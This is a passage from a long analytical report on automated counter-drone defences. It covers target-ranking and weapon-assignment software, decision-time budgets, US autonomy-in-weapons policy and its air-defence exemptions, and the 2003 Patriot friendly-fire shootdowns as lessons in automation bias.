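| A, quadcopter | 3,000 m | 15 m/s | 0° | 200 s | Runway, 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B, one-way attack drone | 9,000 m | 63 m/s | 0° | 143 s | Fuel store, 10 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| C, small fixed-wing drone | 1,500 m | 20 m/s | 60° | 150 s | Barracks, 8 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

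The formula ranks them B, C, A. The closest-first rule would rank them C, A, B and put the attack drone last. An operator who sees only the ranked list can't tell which rule produced it.

The numbers in the formula reflect judgements that the screen doesn't show either. Someone assigned the fuel store a value of 10 and a barracks full of sleeping soldiers a value of 8. If the classifier misclassifies track B as a light aircraft, with a danger weight of 0.1, the track's score falls to 0.7 and it drops to the bottom of the ranking, although its speed, heading and distance haven't changed.

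A drone's heading also causes problems. A drone flying away from every site has no time to arrival, so the designer has to decide what score it gets. If that score is zero, a circling drone will keep rising and falling on the list, as the Geran that circled near the Danube for 50 minutes in September 2025 would have done.

### Matching weapons to tracks

Suppose the base has one gun and one jammer. The gun has a 0.7 chance of stopping B once it is in range, 0.8 against C and 0.5 against A. The jammer has a 0.1 chance against B, which follows a programmed route, 0.6 against C and 0.8 against A. The software multiplies each track's score by the chance of stopping it and looks for the pairing of weapons and tracks with the highest total.

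Assigning the gun to B and the jammer to C gives 4.9 + 1.6 = 6.5, while swapping them gives 2.8. Track A gets no weapon for now because both are more useful against B and C.

Thirty seconds later, C has turned straight towards the barracks, now 1,308 metres away, and the camera shows a munition under it, so its danger weight rises to 1. Its score increases to 12.2, ahead of B at 8.9 and A at 1.1. The recommended pairing stays the same because the jammer has a fair chance against C and almost none against B. Moving the gun to C would lower the total from 13.5 to 10.7. An operator who expects the best weapon to be assigned to the highest-scoring drone might think the software had made a mistake.

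Then the crew jams C and nothing happens. C probably has no radio link, and the software sets the jammer's chance of working against it to zero. The best pairing is now the gun against C and the jammer against B, which is still heading for the fuel store, though the jammer has only a one-in-ten chance of working against B.

That looks worse than it is, because the software has calculated only one round of pairings. If the gun reaches 3 kilometres, B won't be in range for another 65 seconds. The gun can fire at C immediately, turn round, and still have about 48 seconds to shoot at B. Software that plans a sequence would find this answer, but software that optimises each moment separately might find it only by luck.

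If the software re-plans constantly, a gun spends its time turning from target to target, and a person can't make much use of a list that reorders itself every second. Designers therefore often make the software stay with a target unless a new plan is clearly better, and the required margin is another setting.

### The first response on the screen

Dominicus's group listed 15 possible effects on a drone, starting with ignoring it and monitoring it. A screen with two buttons, "jam" and "fire", leaves both out. The operator can still do nothing, but it will feel like a failure to act rather than a choice.

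The equipment installed at a base also limits which responses its software can recommend. According to Dominicus, more than three-quarters of the intervention systems on the market at the time relied on jamming or deceiving a drone's electronics, and most systems had only one means of stopping a drone.

The scoring method above also favours action. A positive score multiplied by a positive chance of success is always more than zero, so using a weapon always scores higher than leaving it idle. To let the software recommend leaving a drone alone, the designer has to subtract the harm that the response might do, which someone also has to estimate. If the jammer is free and track A is the only target left, jamming it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the harm from jamming beside a runway is set at 1, the total becomes −0.28 and the recommendation changes to "watch". Dominicus wanted advice to take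 account of collateral damage and the rules of engagement, which would require a subtraction of this kind.

The order of the options matters because people tend to accept what a machine suggests (automation bias). It matters even more with systems that act unless someone objects.

### A program that learned which drone to shoot first

A designer can let a program find its own rule by trial and error instead of writing a scoring formula by hand. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions in a simulation, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually favours the actions that work better. Palmas used this method to decide which drone each of four guns should aim at.

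The simulation takes place in a box 200 metres long, 200 metres wide and 50 metres high. Fifty drones start at one edge and fly at up to 10, 20 or 30 metres per second towards the other side, which contains three circular zones with values of 2, 5 and 10. The guns need time to turn, and half a second to recharge after each shot. At each step the program chooses one of 50 drones for each gun, which makes 6.25 million possible combinations. It receives a penalty only when a drone hits a zone, equal to the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value.

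Palmas trained the program for 80 million steps and compared it with two baselines. One picked targets at random and, unsurprisingly, did badly. The other was a hand-written rule with the following score, in which a lower number means a more urgent target:

*w* = (1/*e*) × Σ (distance to zone) / (value of zone × radius of zone)

Here *e* is the drone's explosive power, and the sum runs over all three zones.

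Over 500 simulated attacks, damage averaged 52.14 per cent of the maximum possible under the hand-written rule and 40.70 per cent under the trained program, a reduction of about 22 per cent. The guns stayed locked on a target 67 per cent of the time under the program, compared with 53 per cent under the rule.

Learning may explain less of the improvement than it appears to. The hand-written formula leaves out speed and heading, so it gives the same score to two drones in the same place with the same explosive, even if one is flying at 30 metres per second and the other at 10. The trained program received each drone's recent positions and could infer how it was moving. A hand-written rule based on time to arrival would have been a fairer comparison. Palmas mentions rules of roughly that kind but reports results only for the formula above and random choice.

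Every drone in the simulation is also hostile. There are no birds, friendly drones or stray hobby drones, and the program is not penalized for debris. It has learned which target to shoot first, on the assumption that it should shoot them all. If it took its targets from the one-in-five alarm described earlier, most of them would be harmless objects.

Palmas says the program is "not intended to operate as a fully autonomous controller" and describes it as decision support, with a person approving or changing its recommendations. The experiment didn't test this, because the program's choices went straight to the simulated guns. A drone flying straight at 30 metres per second reaches the most valuable zone in about five seconds, and the program may redirect four guns many times before then. A person could approve the whole defence in advance or stop it, but could hardly check each choice. A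 longer-range version with fewer drones might leave time for an operator to consider its recommendations, but that would still have to be tested.

### One person at the last step

In late September 2026, the Dutch software company Intelic tested a full chain of automated steps at a disused airbase by the North Sea. According to Military Times, its software, Nexus, combined data from other companies' radars, sensors and cameras and identified a mock target as an enemy attack. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to confirm that the object was an enemy drone. A person made the final decision to launch the interceptor, but Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous.

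This account comes from the vendor, Intelic, which has a 30-million-euro contract to upgrade Dutch air defences. One successful interception doesn't establish a false alarm rate or show how the system performs when friendly drones are also in the sky. As in Fortem's test, the organisers knew before take-off that the target was a mock enemy, so the test didn't cover working out whose drone it was.

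The software had classified the object as hostile, and a second automated check had given the same result, before the person at the control panel made the decision. The second check depended partly on the first, because the scout flew to a place that the first had chosen. Engineers could select and operate each component from the panel, so an operator could perhaps have looked through a camera and formed a separate view. There might not be time to do that against a jet-powered drone.

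The case for this kind of automation is strongest in the steps before launch. LB.ua's *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026), citing Reuters, quotes Intelic engineer Anika Kempter as saying that human communication in Ukraine can take several minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. Units sometimes pass on decisions by phone or chat app. Software that delivers the same information in a second gives the commander more time to think, unless the commander's superiors shorten the deadline to match.

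Intelic described Nexus more modestly in late 2025. IO+'s *Intelic AI rewrites rules of drone warfare with unified command* (2025) says the company focused on low-level automation that soldiers wanted, with predictable behaviour and simple training. Intelic's Miel van den Brekel said the company would build trust first and extend the software's capabilities later, so the two descriptions are compatible.

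Other manufacturers also put the person at the end of the process. New Atlas' *Airbus "Bird of Prey" interceptor drone makes catch on first flight* reports that a human operator ordered the weapon release in Airbus's demonstration on 30 March 2026. IO+'s *Fiducial brings frontline-tested autonomy to counter-drone fight* (2025) quotes Andreas Verbruggen, who runs the Delft company Fiducial, on the human operator in its interception system: "It's not necessary, but we choose to include the operator for now". The article also reports that the core of the system uses no artificial intelligence, so ordinary software can take over as many of the steps as AI can.

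### Ten military projects under review

Outsiders rarely learn how armed forces check settings like these. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a partial view in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to GAO, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of artificial intelligence by February. One is Maven, which finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The software strongly influences where analysts look, though they still judge what they see.

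The auditors also questioned ten officials, each involved in a different project. One of those projects would equip the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle with sensors that detect and track enemy drones in real time, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary of the review in the Russian newspaper AiF.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks with using the project in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an article by the American broadcaster NPR. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memorandum. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

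The six teams that had found risks are not necessarily the ones to worry about, because a team that looks for risks should find some. Some projects were also at an early stage, when it may be too soon for a monitoring plan. The ten selected projects can't represent all 378, and the answers don't show how well any particular drone filter works. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

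The office that promotes the tenets is understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to share solutions between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations on staffing and a charter for the council. Defense Secretary Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument when a country's bases have drones overhead and no working equipment, but it is a less persuasive reason not to check the equipment once it is running.

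Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to recognise when it may be inappropriate to delegate a decision to a machine. This is harder with a filter than with a gun, because an operator can watch a gun turn towards the wrong object but can't see the tracks a filter has removed.

Monitoring the software matters for the same reason. Someone annoyed by a false alarm may report it, but a missed drone may go unnoticed unless it does damage. A threshold that worked in March may be wrong by October because birds migrate, trees come into leaf and attackers change drone models. A base can check by flying its own drones past the sensors on ordinary nights and counting how many appear on the screen, and by having someone review a sample of the tracks the software discarded.

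## When may a system fire without approval of each shot?

Even when software sorts the tracks for a crew, a fast drone may arrive before anyone can approve a shot at it. Suppose a radar first detects a drone 3 kilometres away, flying straight at the base at 50 metres per second, a little slower than a Shahed. It will arrive in 60 seconds. If classification takes 20 seconds and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach the drone, the crew has 15 seconds to decide whether to fire.

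At 150 metres per second, the drone arrives in 20 seconds, and classification takes up all of that time. The crew would have to launch the interceptor five seconds before the radar detected anything. This speed is plausible, since the jet-powered drones that Romanian pilots shot down in October 2026 flew at about 125 metres per second.

### The time budget

The time left for a decision is whatever the other steps don't use:

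decision time = *R* / *v* − *c* − *f*

Here *R* is the distance at which the radar detects the drone, *v* is the drone's speed, *c* is the time for classification and *f* is the interceptor's flight time. With *c* at 20 seconds and *f* at 25, the results are:

| Detected at | Time to decide at 50 m/s | Time to decide at 150 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 15 s | None (25 s short) |
| 6 km | 75 s | None (5 s short) |
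| 9 km | 135 s | 15 s |
| 15 km | 255 s | 55 s |

The times in the table are optimistic because they assume the interceptor can meet the drone directly above the base. If the commander wants the wreckage to fall at least 500 metres away, the 15 seconds in the first row drop to 5.

Detecting the faster drone at 9 kilometres instead of 3 gives the commander back the 15 seconds. A second radar placed 6 kilometres out can do this, at least against a drone that comes from that direction. Increasing the first radar's power is a poor alternative. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so tripling the range takes 81 times the transmitted power if nothing else changes, and extra power doesn't help when a hill is in the way.

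The crew can also launch an interceptor before the commander decides whether to attack. If it takes off as soon as the radar detects the slower drone, it flies while the software classifies the drone, and the commander has up to 40 seconds to confirm the attack or call it off. The interceptor must be able to keep pace with the drone and turn back, which a shell can't do. An early launch doesn't help the commander against the faster drone at 3 kilometres, because the drone still arrives just as classification ends.

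A commander can also run out of time when many drones arrive at once (saturation). Suppose ten of the slower drones appear together at 3 kilometres and the software classifies them all in parallel. A commander who needs five seconds for each approval can approve only three in the 15 seconds available. Approving all ten separately takes 50 seconds, so the radar would have to detect them at 4.75 kilometres. For thirty drones, it would have to detect them at 9.75 kilometres.

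A commander who is only slightly too slow can also fall too far behind to stop drones that arrive one after another. If the software finishes classifying a new drone every 10 seconds and each approval takes 12, the first approval comes 12 seconds after its drone is classified, the second 14 and the third 16. The third misses the 15-second limit by one second, and the delay grows by two seconds with each drone after that.

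Approving all ten tracks as a group removes the queue of separate approvals, but the commander no longer looks at each track. If one of them is a friendly drone returning home, someone has to notice within 15 seconds.

### Defences that already have an automatic mode

Navies had little time to approve each shot long before small drones appeared, because an anti-ship missile flying just above the waves stays below the horizon until late in its flight. At 300 metres per second, a missile that appears 25 kilometres away hits the ship in 83 seconds. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that entered U.S. Navy service in 1980, is a last defence at about 1.5 kilometres. The same missile covers that distance in five seconds. The gun can track a target and wait for a sailor to order the shot, or it can be set to fire automatically at anything that meets preset criteria, such as speed and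 a course towards the ship.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's radar to longer-range missiles. Its crew writes conditional rules, called doctrine statements, that set how the system treats tracks with a given speed, height, position or identity. Under the most permissive setting, Aegis can engage a qualifying track by itself. The Patriot, a land-based missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator starts each engagement, and an automatic mode in which the operator can only intervene.

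The U.S. Army also mounted Phalanx guns on trailers to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar bombs. The rockets and bombs follow a predictable arc, so radar can calculate within seconds where one will land. The gun's shells self-destruct in the air if they miss, which reduces the danger to people below.

Armed forces keep the exact settings secret, but the general arrangement is public:

| System | Who permits the automatic mode | Main limits | How a person can stop it |
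|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on ships | The captain, through the watch team | Short range; speed and course of the target | Hold fire or leave automatic mode |
| Aegis | The captain, who approves the doctrine statements | Area, height, speed and identity | Cancel the engagement, or turn a key that blocks firing |
| Patriot | The fire unit, under orders from higher air defence command | Target type, mainly ballistic missiles, and assigned area | Order a hold or return to semi-automatic mode |
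| Land-based Phalanx | The base's air defence commander | Objects on a rocket's or mortar bomb's arc; firing sectors | Hold fire, for example when a friendly aircraft approaches |

In each case a person decides that the danger justifies the automatic mode and turns it on in a limited area. The targets are also distinctive, since few friendly objects fly just above the sea towards a warship at 300 metres per second. A hostile quadcopter, however, may be identical to a friendly one, so the record of these weapons only partly supports automatic fire at small drones. Even with distinctive targets, crews and machines have made fatal mistakes, as when Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

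Being able to stop an automatic gun is also less useful than it seems once the gun is firing. A Phalanx fires about 75 rounds a second, so if a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a mistake and react, the gun has already fired about 150 rounds, and stopping it can only prevent the next mistake.

### Interceptors that home after a person has launched them

A Phalanx in automatic mode both selects its target and fires at it. An interceptor drone that steers itself into a target looks just as automatic from the ground, but if an operator has picked a particular track and launched the interceptor at it, the interceptor only has to find that track again and hit it.

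The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons makes the same distinction. Its glossary, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" weapons that home by themselves, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

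That condition affects how a crew should use an interceptor drone. Suppose its seeker covers 10 degrees to either side and a friendly drone is flying 100 metres beside the target. If the seeker switches on at 1,000 metres, its view extends 176 metres to each side and includes both drones. At 500 metres, it extends 88 metres and includes only the target. The operator chose the same target in both cases, but in the first the interceptor might attack the friendly drone instead.

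A system is also semi-autonomous when an operator approves a specific group of targets together. Under the glossary, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is specific enough, but a general type of target is not. An operator who selects six Gerans on the screen has therefore chosen a specific group. If the operator instead tells the system to shoot down any Geran it finds that night, the system selects the targets.

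Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises the harder question of whether drones sent to attack a tank formation may still search for the individual tanks if the formation scatters before they arrive. Air defenders could face the same question if the six Gerans flew behind a ridge and five similar tracks came out in different places. The operator's approval covers those tracks only if the software has correctly matched them to the original Gerans.

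### What the American directive allows

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to be involved in the decision to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". War on the Rocks, an American defence website, likewise points out that the policy, Directive 3000.09, does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

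The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. At the hypothetical air base, appropriate judgement could mean approving one shot, or deciding to turn on an automatic gun for the next ten minutes.

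The directive is stricter about process. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

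The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon:

- finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks an operator;
- takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- works under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool it;
- gives trained operators clear feedback and a clear way to switch its functions off.

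Before fielding, they also confirm that someone is monitoring the weapon's surroundings, data and use for changes. Some officials in the GAO review were unsure about such monitoring, although KJZZ reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's tenets.

#### The exemptions for air defence

Most automatic drone defences could avoid this senior review. The directive exempts an autonomous weapon if operators supervise it, it selects equipment (materiel) as its target, and it provides local defence against attacks that are too urgent or numerous to handle otherwise. It must defend an installation with personnel, or a vehicle or vessel with people aboard.

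An automatic gun fits this description well when it protects an air base from 30 Shaheds, but poorly when it fires at a lone quadcopter 200 seconds away, because the crew then has time to approve the shot. The base might use one gun for both, so the exemption depends on intended use as well as on the hardware. Combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside the exemption's limits without specific approval.

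The Department of Defense's 2012 version was narrower. It excluded "selecting humans as targets" and covered the static defence of crewed installations. The 2023 version refers to equipment as targets instead, and adds networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from the site it protects. It also exempts supervised weapons defending deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

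A crewed aircraft arguably counts as "materiel" even though there are people inside it, so the word may protect a pilot less than it appears to. That protection would have to come from the rules of engagement and the law of war, which still apply.

Another exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as drone jammers. It does not require an operator to supervise the weapon, so a jammer could start by itself without a senior review. This is reasonable over an empty training area but less so beside a runway or a crowd, because a drone that has lost its link may fall on someone. A net is harder to classify, since it is usually non-lethal but stops the drone physically.

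An interceptor with a choice of modes, such as Airbus's Bird of Prey, would count as autonomous even if its crew normally approved each shot. The directive requires the senior review for weapons with both kinds of mode, unless their intended use is exempt. Similarly, Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as reportedly able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

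Exempt weapons still need legal review, testing and trained operators. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for weapons that are not exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. Transparency would also help with the exemptions, because programme officials must document why a weapon needs no senior review, but outsiders rarely see those documents.

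Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 speeds up the ordinary checks. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should complete their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and approvers will issue interim permission when tests show low or manageable risk. The memo does not change Directive 3000.09. But for a supervised gun that doesn't go through the senior review, these faster checks may be most of the outside scrutiny it gets.

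### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update is meant to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI across national security work and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment.

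The memorandum does not directly permit a weapon to fire without approval. It requires AI systems to have "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A commander could meet that definition by reprogramming a gun the morning after it shot down a friendly drone. The 2023 directive is stricter about supervised weapons, requiring that operators be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the new directive replaced that requirement with the memorandum's definition, the change would matter a good deal for air defence.

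Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week later. He warned Hegseth in a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026) that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there after such an incident, and that risk gives an adversary a reason to cause one deliberately. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis, and asked for answers by 26 June on safeguards, allied briefings and staff assigned to prevent civilian harm.

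The point about deliberate incidents applies particularly well to air defence. Someone who knows that an automatic gun protects a base near an airport could fly a cheap decoy beside the approach path and hope the gun fires in the wrong direction. However, Gallego wrote about a revision he hadn't seen, and an update could just as well add safeguards against this trick.

The deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September. Just Security had described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the department wanted its new command for drones and robots to start work by October 2027, but did not mention a revised directive. The department may have finished the update without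 releasing it. Until a new version is released, the 2023 version is the best public guide.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for selecting targets without disclosing the change, which Bloomberg reported in June. NDTV carried the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which quotes the doctrine as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine presents such systems as a future development and acknowledges the moral and legal difficulties.

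A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with automatic air defence only if "AI" excludes older weapons such as the Phalanx, whose software follows fixed tests. The kind of software makes little difference to the danger for an aircraft crew in the gun's path.

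Congress might settle part of the question. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for appropriate human judgement into law. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to end an engagement, and records of how they selected targets. The military would also keep a database of failures and near misses, which would be useful because near misses leave no wreckage to investigate. The House version gave the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from NOTUS, reports that even the stricter draft does not specify what human judgement involves.

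CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change: to count software as an autonomous weapon if it selects targets and directs other weapons to engage them. Under the present wording, people tend to look at the gun or drone that delivers the force. At the air base, threat evaluation and weapon assignment software might choose both the track and the gun that fires at it. The proposal would bring that software clearly within the directive. It seems right in principle, but reviewers would need to distinguish software that recommends a shot from software that orders one, and a single setting may switch a system between the two.

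### NATO, Britain and Ukraine

NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is a plan to strengthen the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus using networks of sensors and uncrewed weapons. Its planners have said that humans will still decide whether to use weapons. That could mean approving each shot, or allowing automatic fire along a stretch of border for an hour. The difference matters because the same network might have to stop both slow Gerans and jet-powered ones, which leave less time for a decision.

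Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this wording allows the involvement to come before the shot. A British warship's captain can therefore turn on an automatic gun without breaching the policy, if the captain's control suits the circumstances.

Ukrainian practice is easier to describe for attack drones than for air defence. CSIS says a typical mission by a small piloted attack drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine. So Ukrainian crews commonly let software carry out part of an attack while a person chooses the target, which is close to the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

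CSIS is describing how Ukrainian air defence crews work, not a legal limit on them. They work this way partly because today's drones need so many people, and CSIS expects software to take over more of their tasks. A unit facing a few slow drones can easily leave the decision to its commander, but may find that much harder against dozens at once.

### The argument for permission in advance

The argument for extending pre-delegation to a machine has four premises:

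1. Some attacks arrive before a person can approve each shot.
2. Unless someone or something shoots, those attacks will do serious harm that the defender can't prevent in another way.
3. Within the limits set beforehand, the system can distinguish attackers from everything else well enough.
4. A commander can choose those limits sensibly in advance and remain responsible for the results.

If all four premises are true, requiring approval for each shot means accepting serious harm that the defender could have prevented. But each premise depends on local facts, so the argument may hold for a warship and not for a barracks.

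The time budget supports the claim that speed requires automatic fire when a drone flies at 150 metres per second and is detected at 3 kilometres. But time is short partly because of where the defender placed the sensors. If they detect the same drone at 9 kilometres, the commander has 15 seconds to decide, and at 15 kilometres nearly a minute. Defenders who can afford more radars should therefore be slow to conclude that the speed of attack requires automatic fire.

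Earlier detection works less well against saturation. If 30 of the faster drones appear at 15 kilometres, the commander has 55 seconds and can approve 11 of them at five seconds each. Approving all 30 would require detecting them at 29 kilometres. Against that many drones, approving targets in groups or letting the system fire within a limited area is probably more realistic.

Concrete shelters, nets over equipment and spare aircraft parked at another base reduce the damage from a drone that gets through, even when everyone is asleep. Suppose a small drone would destroy an unprotected fighter nine times in ten, but a sheltered one only one time in ten. The shelter then cuts the expected damage from a missed drone to one-ninth of what it was, so the commander can wait longer before firing. These measures work well for parked aircraft and fuel but are almost useless for a city such as Galati,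 which is too large to shelter.

The system doesn't need to identify every object if the commander limits where and at what it may fire. At the air base, the automatic mode might cover only objects below 300 metres that fly towards the fuel store at more than 100 metres per second. This would exclude nearly all helicopters and most aircraft about to land, because they fly more slowly. It would also exclude an ordinary Shahed, which flies at 63 metres per second, but that lower speed gives a person more time to decide.

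Limiting how long the automatic mode is on also reduces the risk of firing at harmless aircraft. Suppose 20 friendly or civilian aircraft pass through the zone each day, and the system mistakes one pass in 100,000 for an attack. If the automatic mode is on all year, it will fire at a harmless aircraft about once in 14 years. If it is on only during 20 half-hour raids a year, about eight aircraft will pass while it is active, and the expected interval between such errors rises to 12,000 years.

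The second figure is too optimistic, because during a raid damaged aircraft return by unusual routes and jamming can interrupt the signals that identify them. If the system makes mistakes 100 times as often in those half-hours, the interval falls to 120 years. That is still much better than leaving the mode on, but across 100 bases it would mean nearly one such incident a year. These rates are invented, and a military would need good measurements of its own before relying on a calculation like this.

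A limited zone protects an aircraft only if the weapon's crew respects it. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely. The gun worked as intended, but investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement area.

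War on the Rocks argues that talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have, and that policy should emphasise the judgement people make before they deploy a weapon. This argument has some merit, because a commander who spends an hour studying flight paths and the locations of houses may make a better decision than one who has 15 seconds to assess a red symbol on a screen.

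A commander who permits automatic fire in advance must predict what will be in the sky. Suppose the commander checks the traffic at 6 p.m. and permits automatic fire over the river all night. At 3 a.m. a medical helicopter changes its route to cross the river. If the rule includes slow targets, the helicopter may be in danger, even though the permission was sensible when the commander gave it. An enemy can also cause surprises deliberately, for example by sending slow decoys until the commander relaxes the speed limit to include them.

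For this reason, the permission should expire quickly, and should end at once if air traffic control loses contact with a nearby aircraft. If the permission lasts half an hour, someone must check the air traffic again before renewing it. Even if that person has too little time to approve each shot at a jet-powered drone, they have half an hour to notice the helicopter.

Given these replies, the case for automatic fire is strongest against fast, uncrewed targets, over water or cleared ground, during an attack that has already begun. The case is weak at an American base in peacetime, because most detected drones are slow and probably belong to hobbyists, and civilian aircraft may be close by. The Pentagon task force's handbook similarly distinguishes home territory from combat. Border towns such as Galati are harder cases, since wartime drones can arrive there amid peacetime air traffic. To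 use an automatic gun there, someone would have to decide to close the airspace before the drone arrived.

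## How do people go wrong when a machine advises them?

A half-hour limit on automatic fire protects the medical helicopter only if somebody notices the helicopter. People who supervise machines can go wrong by accepting false information or by failing to use correct information. In 2003, American Patriot crews accepted false labels on their screens and shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a climbing airliner that they believed was descending, although their consoles showed its correct altitude.

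### The Patriot shootdowns

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew below was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

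The board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending jet met those criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had only a relayed radio link to their headquarters and poor information about the air traffic around them.

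A crew could easily have counted the missing reply twice, because it was one of the criteria the software used to classify the track. A missile symbol and a failed query together were therefore weaker evidence than they appeared. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. It assumes 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, roughly the ratio of sorties to missiles that the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel advising the Pentagon, reported for the war. It also assumes that the flight profile is 20 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft, and a missing reply 50 times as common.

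- Counting the missing reply once: 20 × 50 / 4,000 = 0.25, or odds of 1 to 4 that the object is a missile, a 20 per cent chance.
- Counting it twice: 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, or odds of 12.5 to 1, a 93 per cent chance.

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, which ordered one of them to prepare to launch. The target was actually an American F/A-18, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died when it was shot down. The published summary of the investigation did not explain why the batteries had misidentified his aircraft, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Both reports came from the same type of system, so a weakness in its software could have misled both batteries, and the second report may have done little to confirm the first.

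U.S. Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It also decided not to discipline anyone over the F/A-18 (Ricks, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). Both outcomes seem fair to the soldiers, who had largely done what the Army trained them to do: react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

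Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the errors to decisions made years earlier. Hawley worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which a general had asked to explain how the air defence branch got into this position. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information didn't reach operator training. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

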